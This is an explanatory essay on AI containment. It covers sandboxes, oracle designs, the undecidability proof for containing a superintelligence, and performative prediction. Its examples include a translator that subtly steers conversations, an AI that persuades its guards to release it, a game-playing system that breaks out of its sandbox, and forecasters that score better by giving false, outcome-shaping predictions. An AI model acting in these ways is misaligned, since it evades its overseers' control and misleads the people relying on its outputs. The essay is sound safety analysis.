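# Can a sandbox contain an AI system that acts on the world through its outputs?

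## Sandboxes, outputs and the translator example

A sandbox is a computing environment that restricts what a program can read, write and contact. Software engineers use sandboxes to run code they do not trust. A web browser, for instance, runs each page's scripts in a sandbox so that a malicious page cannot open the files on the visitor's disk. AI developers restrict AI systems in similar ways. They cut the internet connection, expose only one folder, or run the system on a simulated computer that they delete when the job is over. Older texts on AI safety use the word "box" for a sandbox and "boxing" for confining a system in one.

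These restrictions narrow the routes by which a system can reach the world, but a sandbox that closed all of them would make the system useless, because its answers would never reach anyone. A useful sandbox therefore has an output channel, a permitted route by which the system's answers or actions reach people or other systems. The channel can be wide, such as a program that sends emails and places orders, or narrow, such as a line of text on one screen. An oracle, an AI system allowed only to answer questions, is an often discussed design at the narrow end. An oracle cannot sell a house itself, but someone who asks it whether to sell their house will probably act on the reply, so its answer can contribute to the sale.

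Researchers disagree about how well a sandbox can contain an AI system that acts on the world through its outputs. The hardest case to think about is a system that changes the world through its answers without aiming to.

### From confinement to containment

The underlying computer security problem is older than the AI systems that now raise it. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, in which a customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants assurance that the program cannot pass the data to anyone, including the program's owner. Blocking the program's access to files is not enough, because it can also signal through things not meant for communication, such as how heavily it loads the machine. Lampson called these covert channels. The program can also signal through messages it is allowed to send. Lampson's example was the bill for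 the service, which the program's owner has to receive and whose figures can encode a little of the customer's data.

Lampson was worried about secrets getting out. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) extends the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with roughly human ability at most intellectual tasks, and is concerned with what a powerful system might do. It defines containment as preventing such a system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, while keeping observations of it during testing trustworthy. It gives both parts equal weight because the container is meant to let researchers test a system they do not yet understand. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as names for the same thing. It says containment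 is not a long-term solution, but gives researchers time to build systems that would not need containing.

The 2016 paper lists six requirements for a container. It should block channels that the developers did not intend, including radio interference and data left on a disk between tests. It should keep the system from altering its own logs, run checks that halt the system if it strays, and make every run repeatable. Separate experiments should be unable to exchange information. After a test, operators should be able to restore the hardware to a pristine state, which the paper calls a secure reset. The list is based on a simple model of a well-behaved program as a series of pure, deterministic function calls, and a breach of containment is a departure from that model. In such a program, the same inputs always give the same outputs, and the computation affects nothing else.

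However, the picture covers only what happens up to the output, so it still holds when a person reads an answer and acts on it.

Babcock and colleagues recognise that outputs can be dangerous. In their account, the container supplies the mechanism, but developers must set the policy on who may communicate with the system and through what medium. They would forbid two-way conversation with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence, and at still higher levels they would handle even log files and performance figures with great care. They also discuss Yampolskiy's earlier proposal to limit the output to a small number of multiple-choice questions. They judge this effective against a system that tries to talk its way out, but expect it to severely hamper the system's usefulness. They call measures with drawbacks this serious "heavy" containment, and use "light" for measures that burden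 developers no more than an extra software library would.

Both papers describe danger from a system that has goals. In the 2017 paper, the contained system probably has motives to falsify tests, gather resources and hide copies of itself. The 2016 paper opens with a system trained to get high scores at Super Mario Brothers. It exploits bugs in the game, as human players have done, then finds bugs in the software that runs the game and ends up running its own code on the server, all to score more points. This system starts with no interest in the outside world, but it still gains influence by breaking out of its sandbox, and a more secure sandbox would have stopped it.

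In current practice, "containment" has a more modest meaning. *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 engineering account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contrasts containment with supervision of agents, which are models that take actions such as running code or editing files. Supervision means watching what an agent does and approving or refusing each step, while containment limits what it is able to do, using sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers) and controls on outgoing network traffic. The aim is to limit the damage from a failure, whatever caused it. For example, when Claude runs code inside Anthropic's chat product, it works in an isolated container whose files last for one session. Anthropic notes that this keeps the possible damage minimal but also limits what Claude can do, since it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files. These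 controls all act on code, files and connections, and not on the text of the answer, which has to reach the user.

### What a model keeps and what it loses

Understanding how a system might influence people without aiming to requires knowing where a language model stores information and when the model changes.

A language model is a neural network, a large calculation whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In the usual short account, given in the essay *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, developers write a mathematical function that encodes the goal, called the objective function, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the system closer to maximising or minimising it. The value of that function is the training score. For a translation system, the score might measure how closely the output matches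 the work of human translators, or it might come from user ratings. The algorithm can improve the score without an explanation of why an adjustment works.

Deployment is the stage at which people use the trained model. The model's weights normally stay fixed during this stage. However, developers may collect conversations and ratings from deployment and train the next version on them, so the consequences of one version's answers can influence the next version's weights.

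Within a conversation, a model works from its context, the text it is given when it produces an answer, including the conversation so far. A chat model that brings up a name from ten minutes earlier takes it from that text, since the conversation does not change its weights. A context reset clears the context but leaves the weights unchanged, so the model handles the next input with no record of earlier ones. This differs from the secure reset in the 2016 paper, which cleans the hardware after a test. Commercial products are moving away from context resets. Anthropic reports that the share of an agent's context that persists from one session to the next keeps growing, through memory features and standing files of instructions.

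### A translator with no aims

The example that connects these ideas comes from *How would a language model become goal directed*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. The thread began when GPT-5 was still hypothetical. Its original poster asked how a program that predicts text could start trying to achieve things. The poster granted that such a program might serve as an oracle for a company or a person, which would be dangerous enough, but found it hard to see how the program would become an actor itself. By 2026 the same person found it "blindingly obvious" how people can turn language models into agents. Most replies described how goals might arise inside a model or how developers might add them. One contributor instead argued that a system could escape its box without having any goals. The contributor claimed to know almost nothing about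 AI, called the example silly and unrealistic, and allowed that modern defences might already have dealt with it.

Suppose that people ask an AI system only for accurate translations. During training, certain phrasings go with better scores because they lead the people in the conversation to bring up subjects that the system happens to translate well. The later sentences are then easier to translate, and the total score rises. In the contributor's version, the system slips in words related to weather, the conversation drifts toward that subject, and the system's translations are excellent.

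The contributor leaves the details open, but here is one way it could happen. A speaker says something that means "let us wait before we decide". The translator could render it in those words, or as "let us see which way the wind blows", and both are fair translations. Suppose the second makes the other speaker slightly more likely to reply with a remark about the wind, and the system translates such remarks well. A learning algorithm that scores the whole conversation would then slightly favour the second translation. Over a very large number of conversations, that slight difference may be enough for the system to learn to choose it. The system doesn't need to represent the other speaker, the weather as a topic worth reaching, or the fact that one sentence leads to another. The users still receive good translations, so they have no reason to complain.

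The contributor argues that the distinction between inside and outside the sandbox loses its meaning, because the system acts on the world merely by being connected to it. People respond to what it produces, and the results come back as scores. The contributor adds that a very powerful language model might act on the world in ways too abstract and subtle for anyone to detect.

Other examples in the same answer involve effects outside the conversation. The translator might become strikingly eloquent whenever business people are likely to be listening, which leads them to pay for more development of AI translators. It might work more slowly for people who build AI, who then demand more computing power for translation. Or it might subtly mistranslate certain business deals, so that a competitor suffers and money flows to its own model.

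The translator is a thought experiment, and the contributor offers no data. The weather case is still coherent if four conditions hold. Three are easy to grant: the system has some freedom of phrasing, as any translator does; its choice of phrase affects what people say next, if only slightly; and it is better at some topics than at others. The fourth, that the score credits an earlier phrase with later success, is more demanding. If developers score each sentence alone against a reference translation, an exchange about the weather two minutes later adds nothing to the score of the sentence that prompted it, so the exchange does not lead the learning algorithm to favor that sentence. The contributor writes as though the system tracked its own rising scores while in use, but a deployed model with fixed weights can learn from those scores only if somebody collects the results and trains on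 them.

The business cases require much more. Sales of AI translators respond over months and through a company's product decisions, so any credit would have to pass back through a very long and noisy chain of events to reach a particular turn of phrase. It is even harder to believe that a system without aims would spoil the deal. In every other case in the answer, the translator chooses among outputs that are good enough, but here it must accept a lower score now for a larger gain later, which may go to a successor. A blind process could in principle arrive at that trade by chance, but accepting a loss for a distant benefit is close to what most people would call planning.

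The contributor also considers resetting the system after every input as a countermeasure, but rejects it because complex tasks require a system to track the results of intermediate steps, and a translator has to follow the conversation. Translation does require context. Turkish, for example, uses one pronoun for "he", "she" and "it", so a system that has forgotten the previous sentence often cannot choose the right English word. This shows that resets would make the system worse at its task, but it doesn't show whether a translator that started afresh with every sentence would still steer people towards the weather.

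Three separate questions follow from the example, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

An output channel filter for lies, hidden messages or attempts at persuasion would presumably pass every sentence the translator produces, since each is a faithful translation and the nudge exists only as a tendency across thousands of them. Limiting the output to a few multiple-choice answers would remove most of the room for nudging, but the system could then no longer translate.

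The contributor assumes that influence can arise without a represented goal, meaning something inside the system that stands for an outcome and guides the choice of outputs towards it. On this view, the influence comes from the training process. If that is right, an inspector could find no intentions in a model that still steers its users. If steering of any consequence instead requires something like a plan, an inspector would at least have a plan to look for.

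A context reset stops this tendency only if it comes from the context. That is the case when the translator continues with talk of the weather because it has gone well earlier in the conversation. A preference for idioms about wind acquired in training would be in the weights, which a context reset doesn't change.

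## Arguments that a useful sandbox cannot be sealed

The translator influences its users through a channel its developers left open on purpose. Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about such channels before large language models existed, and several concluded that nobody can seal a sandbox and still use the system inside.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

The philosopher David Chalmers was interested in how people might survive an intelligence explosion, or singularity, a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems until some are far more capable than any human. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of a talk he gave that year, he proposed letting the process run in a simulated world first. The developers would go slowly, give the systems no external input and allow "no red pills". In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets people leave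 the simulation they live in.

By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a truly leakproof simulated world is impossible, or at least pointless. A system is useful to its makers only if it affects them. They must at least observe it, and information then leaves the simulated world and affects them. The physicist Matthew Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also credits Chalmers with the matching point about inputs, that a machine that isn't allowed to know anything about the real world can't help with any real-world problem.

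A useful system must have some effect on people, but so does a kitchen thermometer, so this alone doesn't show that the system is dangerous. To argue that it is, Chalmers adds further premises about a system that has goals and wants to leave its simulated world. The people who built that world can presumably open it, so a system that can talk to them can ask them to, and can promise to cure diseases or end poverty in return. A system far more intelligent than its makers could work out which messages would get it released. If it had read enough human writing, it might not need messages, because it could behave in whatever way would persuade its observers to let it out. The makers would therefore also have to stop information about themselves from leaking in. Chalmers doubts that they could, since the design of the simulated world offers hints about its designers. He still thinks simulated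 worlds are worth using for early systems, and almost certainly safer than giving those systems bodies.

### Failing walls and harmful answers

In Chalmers's story, the system's words lead someone to let it out, and most of the damage comes afterwards. The story combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the sandbox will fail to contain the system, and the second is that the system's permitted answers are enough to do harm even if it never gets out.

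Writers on containment often argue both that a system could exploit a gap in its container and that it could act through the people it communicates with. Babcock and colleagues, for example, warn that testing a system of human-level intelligence may be unsafe, because the system might tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or convince its operators to do something dangerous. The system needs a gap in the container to do the first two, but it needs only some way of communicating with its operators to convince them, and a test may well include one.

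In *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) expect "stovepiped" containment mechanisms, which are built separately and don't work together or share information, to leave gaps that none of the mechanisms controls. A system could leak through these gaps. They report no test of a container, and their argument leaves open whether better-integrated controls would hold.

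Better integration would not reduce the risk from the permitted answers. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied this problem in oracles in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found considerable challenges even with this narrow design. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong names three hazards for the people who question an oracle: traps, social engineering and dependence. A trap might be a design for a machine that works as promised but also does something its builders did not foresee. Social engineering is a security term for manipulating people into giving away access or information.

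Traps and social engineering suggest a system that is trying to achieve something, but dependence can arise from correct answers alone, even if the system has no aim. If an oracle gives good advice, people will consult it more often and stop practising the skills it replaces, until they find it hard to manage without it. Of Armstrong's hazards, dependence most resembles the case of the translator.

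Roman Yampolskiy, one of Babcock's co-authors, responded to Chalmers by trying to strengthen confinement. His *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012) defines the AI confinement problem, reviews existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposes a protocol for a more secure environment. He suggests restricting a system to a few multiple-choice answers, which addresses both claims because a narrow channel is easier to guard and leaves less room for persuasion. Other designs also narrow the channel, or try to remove an oracle's incentive to influence the people who read its answers. Yampolskiy claimed only that his protocol might delay the harm from a singularity while people benefited from the superintelligence.

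### The proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues put the case against containment in mathematical form in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They define a superintelligence as a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. They assume that someone has already written, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable set of strategies for preventing harm, and conclude that even then no one could guarantee containment.

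"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" models a superintelligence as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. In the paper's definition, the system is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function Harm(R, D) that returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. The function must give the right answer in finite time for every program and input, and it must work in isolation because the check itself must not hurt anyone.

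The proof shows that no such function can exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no general procedure can do this. In the usual modern version of the argument, a programmer with a halting checker could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

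The argument about harm then takes five steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I and, if that run ever finishes, carries out HarmHumans, an explicit routine that harms people and takes finite time.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because it is a calculation isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise harms no one.
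4. Suppose that the function Harm exists, and apply it to HaltHarm with T and I as the input. It returns TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
5. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I. Nothing can do that, so Harm does not exist.

For example, suppose T searches the even numbers above two in order for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. A checker that could tell whether this version of HaltHarm was dangerous would settle the conjecture. A checker that worked for every T would have to settle every mathematical question that someone could turn into such a search.

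To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any other program, that it can take any input that another program can, and that its programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no algorithm solves it.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof that no Harm function exists is sound, but it rules out only a single procedure that judges every program correctly. Some programs are still easy to judge. If T adds two and two and stops, HaltHarm is plainly dangerous, and if T is an obvious endless loop, HaltHarm is harmless. Even Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, grants in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code.

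Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate their argument with busy beavers, which also show that a problem with no general solution can be solved in particular cases. Among very simple programs that eventually halt and have the same number of internal states, a busy beaver leaves the most symbols on its tape. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers in general. When the article appeared in 2016, the record holder with five states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians believed that about 40 other five-state programs would never halt but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that confirmed the record.

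The argument that extends the theorem from programs in general to superintelligence is weaker than the theorem itself. A program can contain an interpreter, which runs any program it is given, and a harmful routine that neither the interpreter nor anything else ever calls. Such a program can simulate any other and has a harmful operation available, yet a programmer could show that the operation never runs. The reduction needs a system that will carry out a harmful operation after an arbitrary calculation if instructed to in its input.

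Their definition of containment also requires the control strategy to allow every harmless action. Without that requirement, containment is easy, because a guard that blocks everything lets no harmful action through. A guard that allows only what it can verify is more useful, though it will also refuse some harmless actions. The Linux operating system takes this approach to small programs that users load into its core. A checker rejects a program unless it can show that the program will finish and use memory safely.

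Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this approach, which computer scientists call formal verification, and mention its use in train scheduling. They think it cannot work for a superintelligence, which would use an unrestricted programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as input. They add that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change seem to require such a system. They may be right, but this is a judgement about how much usefulness people would have to give up, and the theorem isn't relevant to it.

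A limit on running time makes the halting question decidable. If an operator stops every program after a billion steps, a checker can find out whether T halts in time by running it for a billion steps in isolation. Finite memory has the same effect in principle, because a deterministic machine with a finite number of possible states must eventually halt or repeat an earlier state. Real computers have far too many states for this to help in practice, and even with a time limit, checking a program may take as much computation as running it.

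A sandbox can also wait until a program attempts a forbidden operation and refuse it then, without having to predict what the program will do. In the proof, HarmHumans is a separate routine that begins once the calculation ends. An operator who can recognise that routine can block it without knowing whether T will ever halt. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect isolation to fail, and its third step even relies on a calculation that stays isolated.

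Harm is much harder to block when it comes through permitted answers, because a harmful sentence can look the same as a harmless one. Whether "sell the house now" does harm depends on the house, the market and the person who reads the advice. A perfect judge of answers would have to foresee all of this, which would be difficult even if the halting problem could be solved. As Fox notes, Alfonseca and colleagues assume a sufficiently precise notion of harm to humans. Even with such a notion, an operator who judged answers one at a time would probably miss the translator's influence.

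### Claims that go beyond the theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues say that containment is impossible in principle and that strict containment is also infeasible in practice. They also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. The theorem extends Turing's result to any question about what a program computes, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

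They are more cautious in their closing discussion. They note that people run billions of programs on connected machines without a formal guarantee of absolute safety, yet are confident for all practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They say it is not obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and concede that computability theory cannot settle this. They claim only that there are mathematical limits to using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk.

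Fox disputes part of the formal argument. Rice's theorem applies to questions that depend only on a machine's inputs and outputs, and he suspects that containment also depends on how the machine works. On his definition, a contained machine must not leak classified information, meaning any information whose free spread would harm humanity, in its outputs or while computing them. Given a contained machine, someone could build a second one that writes a secret into its memory, erases it and then does exactly what the original does. The two machines would always give the same outputs, but someone watching the second machine's memory could read the secret, so only the original is contained. Fox argues that intelligence also depends on more than inputs and outputs, since people would hardly call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each query. He concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't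 settle whether an algorithm could tell contained machines from uncontained ones, and that the question remains open.

However, Fox also proves that some questions Rice's theorem does not cover are undecidable, and he suspects that containment is one of them. Part of his evidence is a set of role-played games in which a person playing an AI talked a human guard into releasing it. Those games test how well people resist persuasion, not whether an algorithm can classify every machine. His objection also does not affect the 2016 proof about Harm, because that proof uses the halting problem directly.

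Fox's definition has a problem with outputs that is more relevant to oracles. Ideally, he would require that no computable function turn permitted information into classified information, so that a machine could not encode a secret in an innocent message, but he considers this condition too general to enforce in practice. With a suitable code, an ordinary sentence can stand for almost anything, just as the figures on Lampson's bill could carry a customer's data.

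Yampolskiy makes the strongest claims. He wants to show that full control of advanced AI is mathematically impossible, not just unachieved so far. He argues that people can hope for at most "Safer AI", which is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake, because for such risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the journal version of his 2020 paper, he still held that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. But in the introduction to the 2020 paper he says that the control problem is not solvable, while in the next section he says that nobody yet knows its status with any confidence. The paper also concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later work.

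### What a partial container is worth

The claim that partial safety doesn't exist is hard to defend. If a container lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century falls from about 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. That is a very large benefit, even if the catastrophe is human extinction.

Yampolskiy has a point about the long run, because even a small constant risk of failure makes an eventual failure almost certain. That is a reason not to rely on a container indefinitely, but advocates of containment generally have more limited aims. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), for example, offered only a "certain level of safety" against leaks, social engineering and cyberattacks.

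A container can also prevent harm that nobody has foreseen. If operators cut a system's network connection, they stop every attack that needs the network, and they don't need a Harm function to do it. Similarly, if they accept only answers that people can check for themselves, such as the factors of a large number, they remove much of the room for manipulation without having to predict each answer's effects.

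Armstrong argues that oracles are not particularly safe but are still strictly safer than general AI systems, and that operators can add further precautions. This is plausible because a system that is free to act can usually answer questions too, so it can do any harm an oracle can, and more. But an oracle may not be safer in practice if people treat the two systems differently. If they trust a system because it is confined, they may check its answers less carefully or consult it about more important decisions. A company might let thousands of employees rely on an oracle's advice when it would have allowed only one closely supervised team to use an unconfined system.

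## Mathematical models of influence without a goal

The translator's influence is a tendency across many conversations. Mathematical models can describe this tendency, and they show which ways of choosing a system would favour it.

The simplest case is a forecast of a single number. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasts were impossible, because a forecast published with enough authority changes the activity it is about. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that if the outcome varies with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast would come true if published (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. The outcomes form an unbroken line from the left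 edge to the right edge, which must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

### Stable points and optima

Machine learning had mostly ignored the problem until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave it a general form in *Performative Prediction*. A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. In their example, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

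Their main device is the distribution map, written D. It takes a model's parameters, θ, and gives the distribution of cases that will arise once the model is in use. For the bank, D(θ) covers the applicants' finances and their defaults after the bank has started setting rates with model θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

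Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty for error. The model appears in both the loss and the distribution, so it can lower its performative risk either by predicting better or by producing cases that are easier to predict.

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a model that performs at least as well as any other on the data its own deployment produces, so developers who retrain on that data get the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues show that a model can be either one without being the other.

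Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. They collect fresh data under the current model, fit the best model to it, deploy that model and repeat. This procedure converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. To state the condition exactly, let ε measure how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, β how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If the influence is too strong or the loss is too flat, retraining may never converge. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, a paper from October 2026, still relies on this condition.

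### A forecast that alters its own event

Suppose a local news site publishes a probability p that the town's petrol stations will run dry that week. Drivers who read a high figure fill up early, and the stations run dry with probability 0.2 + 0.6p.

The site starts with a forecast of 0.2 and finds that the stations run dry in 32 per cent of weeks. It retrains on those weeks and publishes 0.32, and the share of dry weeks rises to 39.2 per cent. The next forecasts are 0.392 and about 0.435. The gap to 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each time. At 0.5 the forecast stops changing because it matches the share of dry weeks it produces, 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the site scores this forecast by squared error, counting a dry week as 1 and any other week as 0, the expected error is 0.25.

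Suppose instead that the site tries different forecasts, each for a long period, and keeps the one with the lowest error. The expected error of a forecast p is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which is largest at 0.5 and smallest at 0 and 1, where it is 0.20. The site will therefore settle on 0 or 1. The stations run dry with probability 0.8 if it publishes 1 and 0.2 if it publishes 0, so both forecasts are wrong and both affect what happens.

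False forecasts score better here because squared error is the sum of the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability and the unpredictability of the event itself, which is greatest for an even chance. A forecast of 1 adds 0.04 to the error by being wrong by 0.2, but it lowers the unpredictability from 0.25 to 0.16. The score is the same whether a town runs dry four weeks in five or one week in five, although the difference matters to drivers.

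Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of improving a score: learning, which means doing better on the current data, and steering, which means changing the data so that a good score is easier to get. On the data collected while the site publishes 0.5, a forecast of 1 has an error of 0.50, twice that of the honest forecast. Steering reduces that error by 0.30, but only after the site publishes the new forecast and drivers react. Retraining compares forecasts on existing data, so it does not take that reduction into account. For a site that only retrains, the forecast of 1 is a hidden incentive, a way of scoring better that the learning method, as set up, does not find.

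A site that compares published forecasts can move from 0.5 to 1 through a series of small trials, because the error falls from 0.248 for a forecast of 0.6 to 0.242 for 0.7 and 0.232 for 0.8.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a second threshold for how strongly people react, γ/2β, which is half the limit for retraining. If the reaction is weaker than this, and the way the data shift meets a further condition, performative risk has a single lowest point that small steps can find. If the reaction is stronger, the stable point can be the worst model of all. In the petrol example γ/β is 1 and the influence is 0.6, which is below the retraining limit of 1 but above the second threshold of 0.5. Retraining therefore converges, but to the forecast with the highest error. If the probability were 0.3 + 0.4p instead, the influence would be 0.4, and the honest forecast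 would still be 0.5 but would also score best.

That agreement depends on the symmetry of the example. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias shifts a little with the forecast. For example, if the forecast probability of heads is p, the coin might land heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p. The honest forecast is 0.75, because it matches the resulting probability, but a forecast of about 0.83 scores best, and heads then comes up about 77 per cent of the time. Weak influence therefore keeps the reward for exaggeration small but doesn't remove it.

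### When retraining fails to settle

Drivers in the petrol example respond smoothly, but many institutions don't. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed line. A tiny change in the forecast can then greatly change the outcome. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example of such a jump where no stable point exists. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although the optimum is 1/2.

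Perdomo proves that developers can nevertheless always find calibrated forecasts if outcomes stay within fixed bounds and forecasts may be partly random. Forecasts are calibrated when, for instance, events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. This answers Morgenstern, but Perdomo also shows how little calibration guarantees. Suppose that an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and one point less likely when it is higher. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated but has an error of about 0.25, close to the worst possible. A constant forecast of 0 or 1 has an error of 0.01. Anyone who compared the calibrated forecasts with the outcomes would find nothing wrong, and might conclude that the forecasts had no influence.

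A separate difficulty is that very strong influence can keep retraining from converging. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) describes a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. If each extra predicted minute adds a minute and a half of real watching, plain retraining pushes the predictions up without limit. Hardt shows that a large enough penalty on big predictions makes retraining converge, and that the resulting predictions are proportional to the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the model, such as the part due to the video's quality. He extends the analysis to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote.

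Hardt's equations can also be used to measure influence. In the petrol example, the forecast moves from 0.2 to 0.32 and then to 0.392. The second step is 0.6 times the first, and this ratio equals the strength of the drivers' response, so two rounds of retraining would be enough to measure it. However, the method assumes that the response is linear and constant over time, and it does not account for sampling noise.

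Retraining until a model is stable is still much easier than finding the optimal model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can use the data a model produces to check whether it is stable, but must know how people would react to every alternative to be sure that it is optimal. In practice, that means deploying alternatives or building a good model of people's reactions. They also note that the standard theory assumes people react to each model as though it were the first. Users of a real system carry over habits from the previous version. The convergence theorem also assumes a loss with a single, sharply curved minimum, which the loss of a large neural network does not have. The theory is therefore better for showing what can happen than for predicting what a particular language model will do.

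Most of this literature treats the optimum as the better target. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that it is typically more desirable because it gives the lowest risk. Miller and colleagues call repeated retraining inadequate, and Perdomo writes that a good predictor must actively steer the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists methods that estimate the slope of the performative risk and use it to reduce that risk. Aiming for the optimum is reasonable for some purposes. For example, a school that predicts who will drop out wants its predictions to change the outcome. Perdomo notes that developers can also choose a loss that rewards good outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. But if the loss counts only accuracy, aiming for the optimum builds in the influence that people who want a safe oracle are trying to keep out.

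### Scoring rules for oracles

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) starts with the oracle's incentives. A scoring rule gives a forecaster points once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes that the probability is q expects the highest score only by reporting q. Squared error and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. Developers use a form of the logarithmic score to train language models to predict text.

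The guarantee of honesty assumes that q stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. If the report can change q, an honest forecaster expects a higher score when the event is nearly certain than when it has an even chance, so the forecaster can gain by choosing a report that moves the event towards certainty. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under mild assumptions about how the world responds, an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never has the best score.

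Oesterheld and colleagues find that, for squared error with two possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most half the strength of the influence, or 0.3 in the petrol example. If there are only two outcomes and the influence has a known limit, a developer can make this gap as small as they like by choosing a different scoring rule. But every rule that achieves this rewards accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, and when the influence is small, the unavoidable gap grows at least in proportion to it.

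Their simulations suggest that such errors are common. They generated random worlds with five possible outcomes, in which the true probabilities depended on the forecast, and found the best-scoring forecast in 948 of them. The average straight-line distance between that forecast and the true probabilities, each a list of five numbers, was 0.10. In these toy worlds the forecast alone determines the outcome probabilities, so the figure is weak evidence of how far a real forecaster's predictions would be from the true probabilities.

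These results all concern a forecaster that considers its own effect when choosing what to report. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that retraining leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, because each round treats the current probabilities as given. This is the petrol site's first method, which Oesterheld and colleagues recommend for the same reason that Miller and colleagues criticise it.

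An honest forecast can still have a large effect. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The example has three honest forecasts, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If the newspaper starts at 55 per cent and retrains the AI, its forecasts fall to 10 per cent, and if it starts at 65 per cent, they rise to 90. Nothing in the process favours or prevents a run, so the likelihood of one depends on where somebody happened to set the first forecast.

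### Scoring two forecasters against each other

An operator cannot remove a single forecaster's influence by asking for conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen under each action the operator might take. This might seem to work because a forecast influences the world through people's reactions to it, and each question fixes the reaction in advance. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains why it fails, using an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm.

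The operator wants a good outcome and can take one of two actions. The first succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. An honest forecaster leads the operator to take the first action, and its expected logarithmic score is about −0.69. If the forecaster instead gives the first action a probability of 0.2 and reports the second honestly, the operator takes the second, and the expected score rises to about −0.56. The operator ends up with the worse action because its result is easier to predict. The first action is never taken, so nobody discovers that its forecast was false.

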